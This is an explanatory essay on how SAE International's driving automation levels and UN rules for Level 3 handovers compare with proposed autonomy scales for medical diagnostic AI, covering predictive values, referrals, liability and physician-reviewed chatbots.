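# Where the analogy between driving automation levels and autonomous diagnosis breaks down

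## The driving levels and the task of diagnosis

Levels of automation sort machines by how much of a task they leave to a person. The best-known scale covers driving. SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, defines six levels, from a car that a human drives unaided to a car that needs no human driver on any road. Medical AI researchers have borrowed the scale to describe software that reads X-rays, mammograms and other tests. Several of their versions keep the middle level, called "conditional", at which the machine works alone and a human takes over on request.

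How well the driving levels apply to diagnosis depends on how closely reading an X-ray resembles driving a car. This matters in practice because some software now reports examinations as normal without a doctor looking at them, and hospitals and regulators have to decide what such software may do and who is responsible for its mistakes. A level offers a short answer to both questions, provided it means the same thing in a clinic as on the road.

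### Six levels and three questions

The scale is based on what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, reacting to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination. Three questions about a system's role in this task while it is switched on distinguish most of the levels.

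| SAE level | Who steers and brakes? | Who watches the road and reacts? | Who is the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1: Driver assistance | Human and system (the system either steers or controls speed) | Human | Human |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Human, when the system asks |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System |
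| 5: Full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the maker designed a system to work, such as the type of road, the weather, the speed, the time of day and the place. SAE International gives the example of a system for controlled-access motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, on well-kept roads with good lane markings. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 have limits of this kind, while a Level 5 system is limited only by conditions that would also stop a skilled human driver, such as a white-out snowstorm. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 must also enforce their own limits, by not switching on outside the operational design domain and by detecting when the car is about to leave it.

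The fallback is what happens when the system cannot continue because something has broken or the car is leaving its operational design domain. At Level 4 the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. A Level 3 car may manage this in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear shoulder beside it, but its maker cannot guarantee it in all of them, so a human has to be the fallback.

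At Level 3, the human does not have to watch the road. SAE International requires only that the person be "receptive", in the way that people notice a fire alarm when it rings without having monitored it beforehand. When the car issues a request to take over, it keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes the wheel. A handover is the passing of control to a human during a task, within a time limit. Level 3 is the only SAE level whose definition depends on the machine requesting one.

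A level gives less information than people tend to read into it. The maker assigns it, and SAE International says no set of tests could conclusively establish it, because it records a design intention about who does what. Under the standard, a person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is still the fallback. The levels also don't rank systems by merit or sophistication, so "ladder", the usual word for the scale, is a little misleading even for cars. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description therefore has to give both the level and the operational design domain, and even then SAE draws no conclusion about safety from it.

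The standard may have changed very recently. The standards seller Nimonik lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, as the current revision. The levels in the listing's summary still run from 0 to 5, but the wording for Level 5 is now automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive". The definitions above come from the 2021 edition, and medical scales built before the 2026 revision were based on that edition or an earlier one.

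### Reading a test, described in the same way

When a radiographer takes a chest X-ray, the image does not change afterwards. A radiologist or a piece of software examines it and records one judgement in a report. Hours or days later, another clinician reads the report and decides on treatment, more tests or no action. The judgement can be checked only against the ground truth, meaning what the patient really had, as shown by a better test, a biopsy or later events. For some patients, the ground truth is never established.

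The three driving questions fit autonomous diagnosis badly. Steering and braking have no counterpart, since a diagnosis has no physical effect until somebody acts on it. Watching the road corresponds to examining the image, but the image does not change. The fallback also differs. A maker can build software to refer cases to a human when its result is too uncertain. In such a referral, the human receives the whole case, with the same image the software had, and can read it later instead of having to finish a half-made judgement at speed. A minimal risk condition is also easy to reach, at least technically, because the software can issue no result and leave the examination in a queue. The wait could be dangerous for a patient with a collapsed lung, but a department can reduce that danger by reading urgent cases sooner.

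All this concerns reading a single test, which is narrower than what doctors usually mean by diagnosis. A doctor who looks after a feverish patient for a week orders tests, watches how the patient responds to treatment and changes her mind, so her work is somewhat continuous, like driving. The work of machines that adjust a drug dose from minute to minute is even closer to driving. Software that reads X-rays and mammograms does the narrower task, taking in one examination and producing one result.

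### Counting right and wrong answers

Such software typically computes a score for each examination and labels the case suspicious if the score is above a threshold and normal if it is below. As an invented example with round numbers, suppose that 1,000 people take a test, that 100 of them have the disease, and that the software gives the right answer for nine in ten of the sick and nine in ten of the healthy.

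| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags as suspicious | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Software clears as normal | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the software flags, 90 of 100, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, 810 of 900. Sensitivity and specificity are both calculated down the columns, so each measures how the software did on people whose true condition is known.

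A patient holding a result has the opposite problem. She knows the answer and wants to know the truth, and for that one reads along the rows. The positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that a positive result is right, is 90 of 180, or 50%. The negative predictive value (NPV), the chance that a negative result is right, is 810 of 820, or 98.8%. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

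NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

An NPV of 98.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because calling all 1,000 people normal without looking at a single picture would already be right 90% of the time. Only the improvement from 90% to 98.8% comes from the software. The number that matters to a hospital is perhaps the 10 sick people, about one in 82, among the 820 who go home with a normal report.

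Lowering the threshold would catch some of those 10 but add to the 90 false alarms. A maker that wants its software to handle normal cases without a doctor therefore has reason to set the threshold low, so that few sick people fall below it, and to leave everything above it to a radiologist. Autonomous clearing means that the software reports an examination as normal without a human reading it, whereas sign-off requires a clinician to review and approve the finished judgement before it takes effect.

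### Why the scale appealed to medicine

There is a reasonable case for borrowing the driving levels to describe autonomous diagnosis. Most people have heard of self-driving cars, and many have heard that the cars come in levels. In its 2021 announcement, SAE International described J3016, the standard that defines the levels, as the industry's "most-cited reference" for driving automation. A hospital manager who has never read a paper on machine learning can understand from the comparison that there are stages between a warning light and a driverless car.

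Medicine also lacked words for those stages. "Assistive" suits software that circles a suspicious spot for the radiologist, and "autonomous" suits software that issues the report itself. Neither suits software that decides the easy half of the cases and refers the rest, or software that works alone in one clinic and under supervision in another. The car industry had the same problem. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because some people reserved it for Level 5, others applied it to every level, and some American state laws used it for roughly Level 3 and above. A numbered scale with definitions was an improvement.

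The driving levels specify who watches and who steps in, but not who is legally responsible when something goes wrong, which a doctor would want to know before relying on a machine. SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", although they have a partly legal origin. It took most of them from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, whose 2013 report was about the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and added a sixth. The levels assign roles by design, and the sleeping driver shows that a person may not be doing what the role requires. A court or a legislature can attach liability to a role, but the standard does not.

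### Three ways in which diagnosis may not fit

Driving requires continuous control, whereas reading a medical test ends in a discrete judgement. SAE International's standard gives a level above 0 only to systems that do part or all of the driving "on a sustained basis", both during events on the road and between them. Automatic emergency braking acts on its own at the most dangerous moment of a trip, but it stays at level 0 because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. Systems that only warn the driver are also at level 0. Taken literally, the standard would put software that returns one answer about one image at level 0 too.

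Someone who favours medical levels could reply that the exclusion depends on the driver's role, and that software which clears hundreds of X-rays a week changes a radiologist's role a good deal. On this view, the sustained task is the whole stream of examinations. That seems a fair reply, but a handover would then mean returning that stream to radiologists, and it is unclear who would call for that, on what evidence, and whether any time limit would apply. So the question for each medical case is whether it involves a handover at all, or only referrals that are called handovers.

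Driving errors also usually surface sooner than diagnostic ones. When a car drifts out of its lane, the fault is evident within seconds to the people in and around it. In the table above, the 90 false alarms come to light fairly soon, when further tests find nothing. But the 10 missed patients have reports that look exactly like those of the 810 correctly cleared, and their disease may take months or years to show itself. There are exceptions, since a flaw in a car's software can stay hidden for thousands of kilometres until the wrong situation arises, and a fracture missed in an emergency department may bring the patient back the next morning. Still, a request to take over presupposes that the machine can detect trouble while there is time to act, and a confident wrong answer gives it nothing to detect. It is therefore unclear what a maker or a hospital can promise about a level while its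 errors are unknown.

Finally, how well the software does depends on who takes the test. The conditions in a car's operational design domain are things like rain, darkness and faded lane markings, which sensors can detect as they arise. A clinic can write down similar conditions (adults only, certain X-ray machines, a front view of the chest), and software could check many of them from the image file. But an image doesn't show how common the disease is among the people tested. If 10 of the 1,000 people had the disease instead of 100, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 8% instead of 50%, and no single image would show the change. Including a range of prevalence in the operational design domain is probably the most faithful way to apply SAE's scheme. Someone at each site would then have to keep measuring prevalence, which leaves open whether a level that depends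 on those measurements can be assigned to a product in general or only to a product at a particular site.

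## Level 3 cars and the request to take back the wheel

Whether a diagnosis can include a handover depends on what a handover involves, which the rules for cars describe in detail. SAE International's standard sets only a loose minimum of several seconds for a Level 3 handover. The exact timings come from United Nations rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the driver does something else. The UN adopted the rules in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h.

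### One handover, second by second

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while the woman in the driver's seat watches a film on the dashboard screen. She switched the system on with her seat belt fastened, on a road with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The car has to monitor her, and must have registered at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that she could take over, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If she falls asleep, the car has to warn her and, if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, start a handover.

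The handover begins with a request to take back the wheel, which the regulation calls a transition demand. For a cause that is foreseeable when the trip starts, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. It must also issue a demand as soon as it detects a fault in itself or a problem that arises on the way, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance or a load falling from a truck. The driver can also trigger a demand by unbuckling her belt, leaving her seat for more than a second, braking firmly or switching on the indicator.

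The table shows the stages of a handover triggered by roadworks. The distances are for a car that keeps a constant speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal upper limit for this kind of stop.

| Time since the demand | What the car does | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Stops the film, shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and sounds an alarm or vibrates | 0 m | 0 m |
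| 4 seconds at the latest | Intensifies the warning, which must now include vibration | 67 m | 133 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to stop by itself if the driver has not responded, with hazard lights on | 167 m | 333 m |
| About 14 seconds (at 60 km/h) or 18 seconds (at 120 km/h) | Stands still | about 200 m | about 470 m |

If the driver responds, she takes hold of the steering wheel, and the system checks from her gaze or head position that she is paying attention to the road before it switches off. She then has to do nearly all of the driving again at once. Emergency braking and similar aids stay on, and some steering correction may fade out gradually, but the regulation forbids the car from switching to more limited automation that keeps steering or holding the speed for her.

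If she doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, stopping in the least dangerous place it can reach. A car that can change lanes may head for the hard shoulder, and the regulation requires any system that drives faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes. A slower system may stop in its lane. The hazard lights stay on, the car doesn't move again without a human, and nobody can reactivate the system until the engine is restarted. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin this manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

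The car's sensors can't always give ten seconds' warning. At 120 km/h the regulation requires them to detect objects at least 130 m ahead, a distance the car covers in under four seconds. At 60 km/h the minimum is 46 m, or less than three seconds. A handover therefore can't deal with a stopped lorry that first appears at the edge of the sensors' required range. The car itself has to brake, as hard as necessary, and the regulation doesn't let it switch off during an emergency. Handing over to a human suits problems that leave enough time for it, such as an exit, worsening rain or a sensor fault that the car can tolerate for a while.

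### Whether people can take over in ten seconds

Regulators chose the ten-second figure as a minimum, and it doesn't measure how quickly people regain control. In their review, *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) reported that earlier studies put the time for a safe intervention at around 7 seconds. Ten seconds often left a margin if the driver was doing something undemanding, but a sudden obstacle, city traffic or an absorbing activity could require longer. The review found no universally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time and concluded that the limit should adapt to the road, the driver's state and the driver's prior activity.

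The other activity matters because a driver needs situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening around the car. A driver who has watched the traffic for ten minutes knows that a van is in her blind spot, while one who looks up from a film has to find that out as the alarm sounds. Hua and colleagues link longer monitoring of traffic to better awareness and treat poor awareness as one cause of failed takeovers. The regulation's check on the driver's gaze can confirm that she is facing the road, but not that she understands the traffic around her.

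A typical time is also a weak basis for a safety limit. Even if 7 seconds suits most drivers, some will need longer, and the car needs another fallback for them. A driver might respond quickly but badly, for example by grabbing the wheel within two seconds and swerving into the next lane. Hua and colleagues call for more research on the quality of drivers' responses as well as their timing. They also describe studies that documented people sleeping, leaving the driver's seat or driving under the influence with Level 3 systems, so some drivers probably won't respond at all.

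There is little evidence from real traffic. According to Hua and colleagues, US federal crash data up to 13 June 2025 contained no crashes involving Mercedes-Benz's or BMW's Level 3 system. This offers little reassurance because Mercedes had approval in only two states and BMW offered its system only in Germany.

### When nobody responds

The UN rules specify what happens when the driver ignores the request, but the human-factors researchers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan argued that SAE's definition of Level 3 did not. On their reading of the 2016 edition, the system issues a request, waits an appropriate time and switches off, which leaves nobody controlling the car if the driver is asleep, has missed the alarm or can't decide what to do.

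They compared several designs for the request by their expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the driver takes over in time, a the benefit when she does, b the benefit when the car stops itself safely, and c the harm when nobody controls the car.

Request, then switch off regardless: p × a − (1 − p) × c

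Request, then stop safely if nobody responds: p × a + (1 − p) × b

The difference between the two is (1 − p) × (b + c). A car that can stop itself is therefore better whenever the driver might not respond, and its advantage grows as drivers become less reliable. Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a request that the driver may refuse, after which the car stops safely. This design ranks between the other two, because it helps a driver who knows she can't cope but not one who is asleep. A request that gives almost no warning before the system switches off ranks last.

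The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that p stays the same in both designs. Drivers might respond less often if they know that the car will stop anyway, but the drop would have to be large to reverse the result. With invented values of a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 10, and 95% of drivers responding, switching off scores 0.45 and stopping safely scores about 0.98. If only 80% responded because of the safe stop, it would still score 0.9. The second, more serious assumption is that the car can stop safely when it has reached its limits, which SAE's standard doesn't require a Level 3 car to guarantee.

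Inagaki and Sheridan also doubted that people take over well after a long period of inactivity. Their example was Air France flight 447 in June 2009. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot's corrections were sometimes too strong. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. Most drivers have much less training than an airline pilot in taking over from a machine.

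They proposed two changes. SAE could bring back a level from its 2014 edition and place it between Levels 3 and 4. At that level, the car alerts the driver several seconds ahead and stops itself if she doesn't respond. Alternatively, SAE could rewrite Level 3 so that the car provides the fallback when the driver fails to. Neither change would turn Level 3 into Level 4, because a Level 4 car doesn't rely on a human response.

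The 2021 edition of the SAE standard adopted neither fix. Cars that follow UN Regulation 157 already do roughly what Inagaki and Sheridan wanted, so the remaining gap is mainly in the label. A field that borrows "Level 3" without the UN rules borrows a definition that doesn't guarantee a safe stop.

### Why makers have withdrawn it

In August 2025 Hua and colleagues counted three carmakers that had brought Level 3 systems to market, all designed for slow traffic on divided motorways. Honda launched the first in Japan in 2021, for speeds up to about 50 km/h. Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW launched Personal Pilot L3 in Germany in 2024. Nine brands had also announced licences to test Level 3 cars on Chinese roads.

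By late 2026 both German makers had left Level 3 out of their updated flagships. Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Mercedes had dropped it from the refreshed S-Class. In the United States the system had worked only on certain stretches of motorway, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Buyers paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year. Mercedes had also ended its contract with the supplier of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A spokesman said a more useful system would follow in two or three years.

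BMW's reasons were similar. Its system cost €6,000 and drove at no more than 60 km/h, according to TechRider's Romanian report *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă*. The replacement costs €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they keep watching the road. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW still wasn't offering Level 3 on the facelifted 7 Series in November 2026, citing weak demand, but was continuing development.

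Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready but later shelved it without selling it, according to a Chinese report, 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). The report also quotes an assessment by Mobility Global, a car-industry data firm, that Level 3 works in too few conditions, costs too much and gets too little use.

None of these makers blamed drivers who failed to take over, so the withdrawals aren't evidence that handovers are unsafe. They do show how much a maker has to take on to provide them. A Level 3 maker must build a car that can drive without supervision, detect its limits, wait for the driver to take over and stop if nobody does, and it accepts more of the legal risk while the system is on. A Level 2 car needs constant supervision from the driver but works on far more roads. Further up the scale, Hua and colleagues describe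 robotaxi services in the United States and China that operate with no human driver.

In June 2026 a UN forum nonetheless adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The final version amended the requirements for fallback, according to a short notice from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

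### Who is responsible during the ten seconds

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is an example of a law that divides responsibility around a handover. It created an insurance framework for vehicles that the government lists as able to drive themselves safely. The Act still governed listing in May 2026, when the Vehicle Certification Agency last updated its guidance, *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. A car approved under UN Regulation 157 should qualify if its operational design domain includes Britain, but the agency first checks, among other things, for evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules.

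The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, she commits no offence through the way the car drives, although she keeps other duties, such as having insurance. The company behind the system is responsible for its driving. After a transition demand, her protection lasts until she takes control or the period the Act gives her to do so runs out. She then has a driver's responsibilities again, even if she hasn't touched the controls and the car is still braking itself to a stop.

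A rule like this needs a reliable record of who was in control at each moment. UN Regulation 157 requires every approved car to record each activation, each transition demand and its cause, and each driver takeover, with times accurate to one second. After a crash, an investigator can compare those times with the moment of impact.

### Five conditions for a handover

A handover on the road depends on five conditions:

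1. The machine detects that it is reaching its limit. A car has sensors for rain, lane markings and its own faults, and it issues the request because one of them has registered a problem.
2. There is enough time. The car has to keep driving safely while the human gets ready, for at least ten seconds under the UN rules unless something severe has failed.
3. The human can see the situation. The driver has the same road in front of her as the car's cameras do, even if she needs several seconds to make sense of it.
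4. A safe state exists if nobody takes over. A stationary car with its hazard lights on is not completely safe on a motorway, but it is much safer than a moving car that nobody controls.
5. Failure shows at once. Even when a car misreads the road and issues no request, its error is usually visible within seconds.

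## The "conditional" level proposed for medical AI

Medical researchers borrowed Level 3 but have no equivalent of the UN rules, which specify when a car must signal the driver to take over and what it must do if the driver doesn't respond. They kept the word "conditional" and the idea of a human backup, but they disagree about what triggers the human's involvement.

The physician Eric Topol compared medical AI with the driving levels in a 2019 review, *High-performance medicine*. Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak offered a fuller classification in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*, a 2020 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Regulators and developers usually classed medical software as either assistive or autonomous, and the three thought this hid differences that affect patients. They proposed five levels: data presentation, clinical decision support,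 conditional automation, high automation and full automation.

### Three versions of Level 3

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak grade a system by who monitors for medical events and responds to them, who the backup decision-maker is, and how specific the medical field, health system and population are. These criteria match SAE's questions about who watches the road and who is the fallback, as well as its operational design domain, but leave out steering and braking. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary on their research programme's website, describes the result as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

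Bitterman, Aerts and Mak doubt that anyone can safely achieve Level 5 (full autonomy in any medical setting) in the near term, because a developer would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for each new field and population. They also expect clinicians to lose skills and become less attentive as machines take over routine work. To counter this, they propose alerts that keep clinicians engaged and training with simulated failures, both of which would also suit a Level 3 driver.

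*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) follows the driving analogy more closely. It uses five levels, from 0 to 4, and illustrates each with both a self-driving car and an AI that gives drugs. At Level 3, the car requests the driver's help when it can't handle a situation, and the AI changes doses by itself but alerts a human when it is very uncertain. The human may take a while to react, as long as the delay is acceptable for the application. The AI must therefore be able to recognise when its output may be wrong.

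Festor and colleagues mention diagnosis only as a contrast. Some approved software detects strokes in brain scans and automatically alerts doctors, and they put it at level 1, where the AI makes suggestions and a human decides. That software's alerts are about the patient's condition, whereas a level 3 system's alerts are about its own uncertainty.

The choice of drug dosing partly reflects their research, since several of them had developed the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis (organ failure caused by infection). But their definitions would probably have required it anyway, because from level 2 upwards the AI acts on its environment, which a diagnosis by itself doesn't do. They describe diagnostic software as making a single decision about the patient's state, while a dosing system makes a series of decisions, each affecting the next. A human can take over between doses, but there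 is no equivalent point within a single reading of a scan.

Drug dosing also differs from driving. Festor and colleagues note that a sepsis treatment may change blood pressure immediately, affect the kidneys hours or days later and influence the patient's final outcome weeks later. They also argue that a level makes sense only for a particular task in a particular environment, because a robot that mows a lawn badly does far less harm than a car that leaves its lane.

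Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) applied SAE's scale to diagnosis in *Levels of Autonomous Radiology*. Some of them work for DeepTek, a medical imaging company in Pune, India. Their six levels have the same names as SAE's. At Level 3, "conditional automation", the software makes diagnoses without supervision under predefined conditions, which they equate with the conditions in its training data. A radiologist must be available to override the software when those conditions aren't met. The software itself requests human help only at Level 4, in complex cases.

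Ghuwalewala and colleagues place the request for a human to take over at Level 4, whereas in SAE's driving scheme it defines Level 3. They also expect Level 4 software to work regardless of conditions, which SAE reserves for Level 5. A hospital manager who knows the car levels would misunderstand their Levels 3 and 4.

| | SAE International | Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | Festor and colleagues | Ghuwalewala and colleagues |
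|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of levels | 0 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 5 |
| What brings in the human at Level 3 | The car's request | The clinician's role as backup operator | The AI's alert that it is uncertain | A scan taken outside the training conditions |
| Example at Level 3 | Driving on a motorway | Medical AI in general | Drug dosing, weaning a patient off a ventilator | Reading scans |
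| Meaning of Level 4 | The system is its own fallback in set conditions | High automation | No human backup | The AI works in any conditions and asks for help with complex cases |
| Who is responsible at Level 3 | Not covered by the standard | Whoever caused the error | The AI | Left open |

### One suspicious scan

Suppose a 60-year-old man with a cough has a chest X-ray that shows a small shadow, which could be an early cancer or an old scar. The software labels an X-ray suspicious if it scores above 0.50, and this one scores 0.55.

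Under Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's Level 3, the software reads the X-ray and a radiologist is the backup. If the software acts on its score, it reports a suspicious finding and the man goes for a more detailed scan, without a handover to the radiologist. If the maker has designed it to refer cases with scores close to the threshold, the radiologist reads the whole case from the beginning, that afternoon or the next morning.

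On Festor and colleagues' scale, software like this would normally be at Level 1, with the radiologist deciding every case. Raising it to Level 3 would mean letting its reports take effect and having it alert her when it was uncertain. The delay Festor and colleagues allow could then be several days for a possible lung cancer. The radiologist would again receive the whole X-ray.

Ghuwalewala and colleagues' version of the conditional level depends on whether the X-ray resembles the training data. If it does, the software makes the diagnosis whether its score is 0.55 or 0.95. If it doesn't, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new X-ray machine, a radiologist has to override a finished analysis. Either the software or the radiologist must first detect the mismatch. If the software detects it, it can refer the case, which is close to the request they reserve for Level 4. If the radiologist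 has to detect it, she must look at every X-ray, and the system is effectively at Level 2.

A change of population, like a change in prevalence, can be difficult to notice because it may not show in any single scan. Ghuwalewala and colleagues describe a program for detecting COVID-19 that researchers trained on scans from Hong Kong hospitals. It worked extremely well on Chinese data but worse on German data.

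In every version, the man's case reaches the radiologist as a referral. Van Kolfschooten's (2024) legal article on automated medical decisions, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, describes this arrangement without numbered levels. In her example of "semi-automated diagnosis", software classifies images as positive or negative and shows the original image to a health professional only in borderline cases. This describes the arrangement better than "conditional automation" because it specifies which cases a human sees and what she receives.

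Now suppose that a rib hides part of the shadow and the software scores the X-ray at 0.05. That score doesn't count as uncertain, and the image looks like thousands in the training data. The software therefore wouldn't call the radiologist under any of the three versions, and the man would go home with a normal report.

### Who is liable

For assistive software, Bitterman, Aerts and Mak hold the clinician liable, since she makes the final judgement. For autonomous software, they cite the American Medical Association's recommendation that developers be liable for errors. At Level 3, they hold the developer liable for errors the AI causes directly, and the clinician liable for errors she makes after becoming involved as the backup.

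This resembles British law on self-driving cars, except that the British rule depends on timing rather than on who made the mistake. Dividing responsibility by cause works well for the man with the cough if the radiologist receives his X-ray and misreads it, or if the software clears it without her. It works badly if the software correctly refers the X-ray, which then waits in a queue for two months while a cancer grows. Neither the AI nor the radiologist has misread anything, and the fault probably lies with the hospital, which runs the queue.

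A human and a machine can also cause an error together. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, consider software that highlights the part of an image that led to its result. The doctor concentrates on the highlighted part and misses a tumour elsewhere. She read the image last, but she might have found the tumour without the highlighting.

Verdicchio and Perin use such cases to argue against automation levels in medicine. They object that Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scheme has only two parties, the clinician and the AI developer. Their counterexample is a program that looks for malformations in the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. A missed malformation could come from any of these sources:

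- a fault in the MRI scanner
- a fault in the software that cleans up the images
- the reference atlas used to scale each brain, which may make the malformation invisible
- the researchers' geometric model, which may leave out the feature that matters
- a fault in the classifier
- the clinician, who may wrongly overrule a correct result

A deep learning system, which learns from labelled examples instead of explicit measurements, also involves the people who choose its settings and those who supply its training data.

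The list shows that the cause of an error can be hard to trace, but that doesn't rule out levels. A car also has many suppliers, yet British law makes one company answer for the driving while the system is on. A legislature could do the same for diagnostic software and let the company recover its costs from whichever supplier was at fault. Verdicchio and Perin's objection is stronger against a rule that divides liability by cause, as Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's does, than against one that names a responsible party in advance.

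They also dispute the view that an AI can be responsible, which Festor and colleagues' table appears to adopt for Levels 3 and 4. They argue that responsibility requires awareness of one's own decisions, which software lacks, and that punishing a program would have no meaning for society. Even a reader who rejects the philosophy has a practical reason not to list "AI" as the responsible party, because a patient can't claim compensation from a program.

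Verdicchio and Perin propose a "principle of confidence". A doctor may rely on software that others have properly tested, just as drivers rely on each other to follow the rules. She must step in when there are clear signs of error, such as results very different from those she is used to, and she can't rely on software used outside its approved purpose. They concede that she may have to examine the result to find such signs. If the software is too opaque for her to do that, they think she should perhaps make the diagnosis independently, even if nothing looks wrong. That would protect patients from some errors but remove most of the reason for having a Level 3.

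Patients may have some say too. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Van Kolfschooten finds no specific right for patients to refuse automated medical decisions, and lawyers dispute how far Article 22 provides one. If it applies, the man with the normal report would have a better claim to a human decision than the man whose borderline X-ray a radiologist has already read.

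### The scales of 2026

Newer scales deal with some of these problems. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) replaces the operational design domain with a "clinical operating domain", which covers the setting, imaging type, patient type, scope of the procedure, contraindications and "reversibility window", presumably the time in which a clinician can still undo what the system has done. Shujaat mentions that the prevalence of lesions may differ between domains but doesn't include it in the list. Shujaat also grades each function separately, so one product can have several levels.

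This is an improvement, particularly the reversibility window, which describes something medicine needs and SAE's scale lacks. A wrong entry in a report is easy to correct until someone acts on it, unlike a hole drilled in a jaw.

Shujaat reserves Level 3, the "conditional" level, for systems that carry out a task after a clinician has started it, not for diagnosis. His main example is a robot that guides the placement of a dental implant along a path the dentist has approved, with automatic safety stops. The dentist supervises and can interrupt at any time, which is closer to SAE's Level 2. Software that reads dental X-rays stays at Levels 1 and 2, and diagnosis without a dentist appears only at Level 5, in a hypothetical mobile unit for remote areas. The "conditional" level therefore does not help a developer who wants to automate part of X-ray reading. Shujaat also states that nobody has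 yet validated the framework.

In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) solve the problem by leaving out the conditional level. Their scale has three levels (assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous) and covers medical agents, which are programs that can plan several steps and use other software. At the first two levels, a clinician confirms or reviews the agent's work. At the third, the agent runs the whole process, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and passes exceptions to a human. They say no current system fully achieves this.

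Dropping the middle level removes a misleading label but moves the problem of detecting exceptions to the top of the scale. Detection is hard because an agent, as Zhu and colleagues define it, never observes the patient's condition directly and has to infer it from images, earlier reports and test results. It can escalate only the exceptions that this evidence reveals.

"Level 3" has meanwhile acquired further meanings, which differ on whether a human must be involved. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026), it means an AI working alongside humans as a "collaborator". In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of language models in medicine, it is the highest level and covers agents under supervision. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532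 registered studies, uses it for software that is built directly into clinical work, for example to place orders or reroute patients, and that a clinician need not be able to override in each case.

### A chatbot that waits for a doctor

Because a diagnosis can often wait, some developers have built systems that leave time for a physician's review. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, that interviews a patient by text and withholds its advice until a physician has reviewed it.

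The chatbot first asks about symptoms and medical history. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks more questions to choose between them, without revealing the list. Before each reply goes out, a second program checks it for personal medical advice and can rewrite it up to three times. If the patient asks whether she has cancer, the chatbot replies that it can't discuss specific possibilities yet. At the end it summarises what she has said, invites corrections and tells her that a physician will see the transcript.

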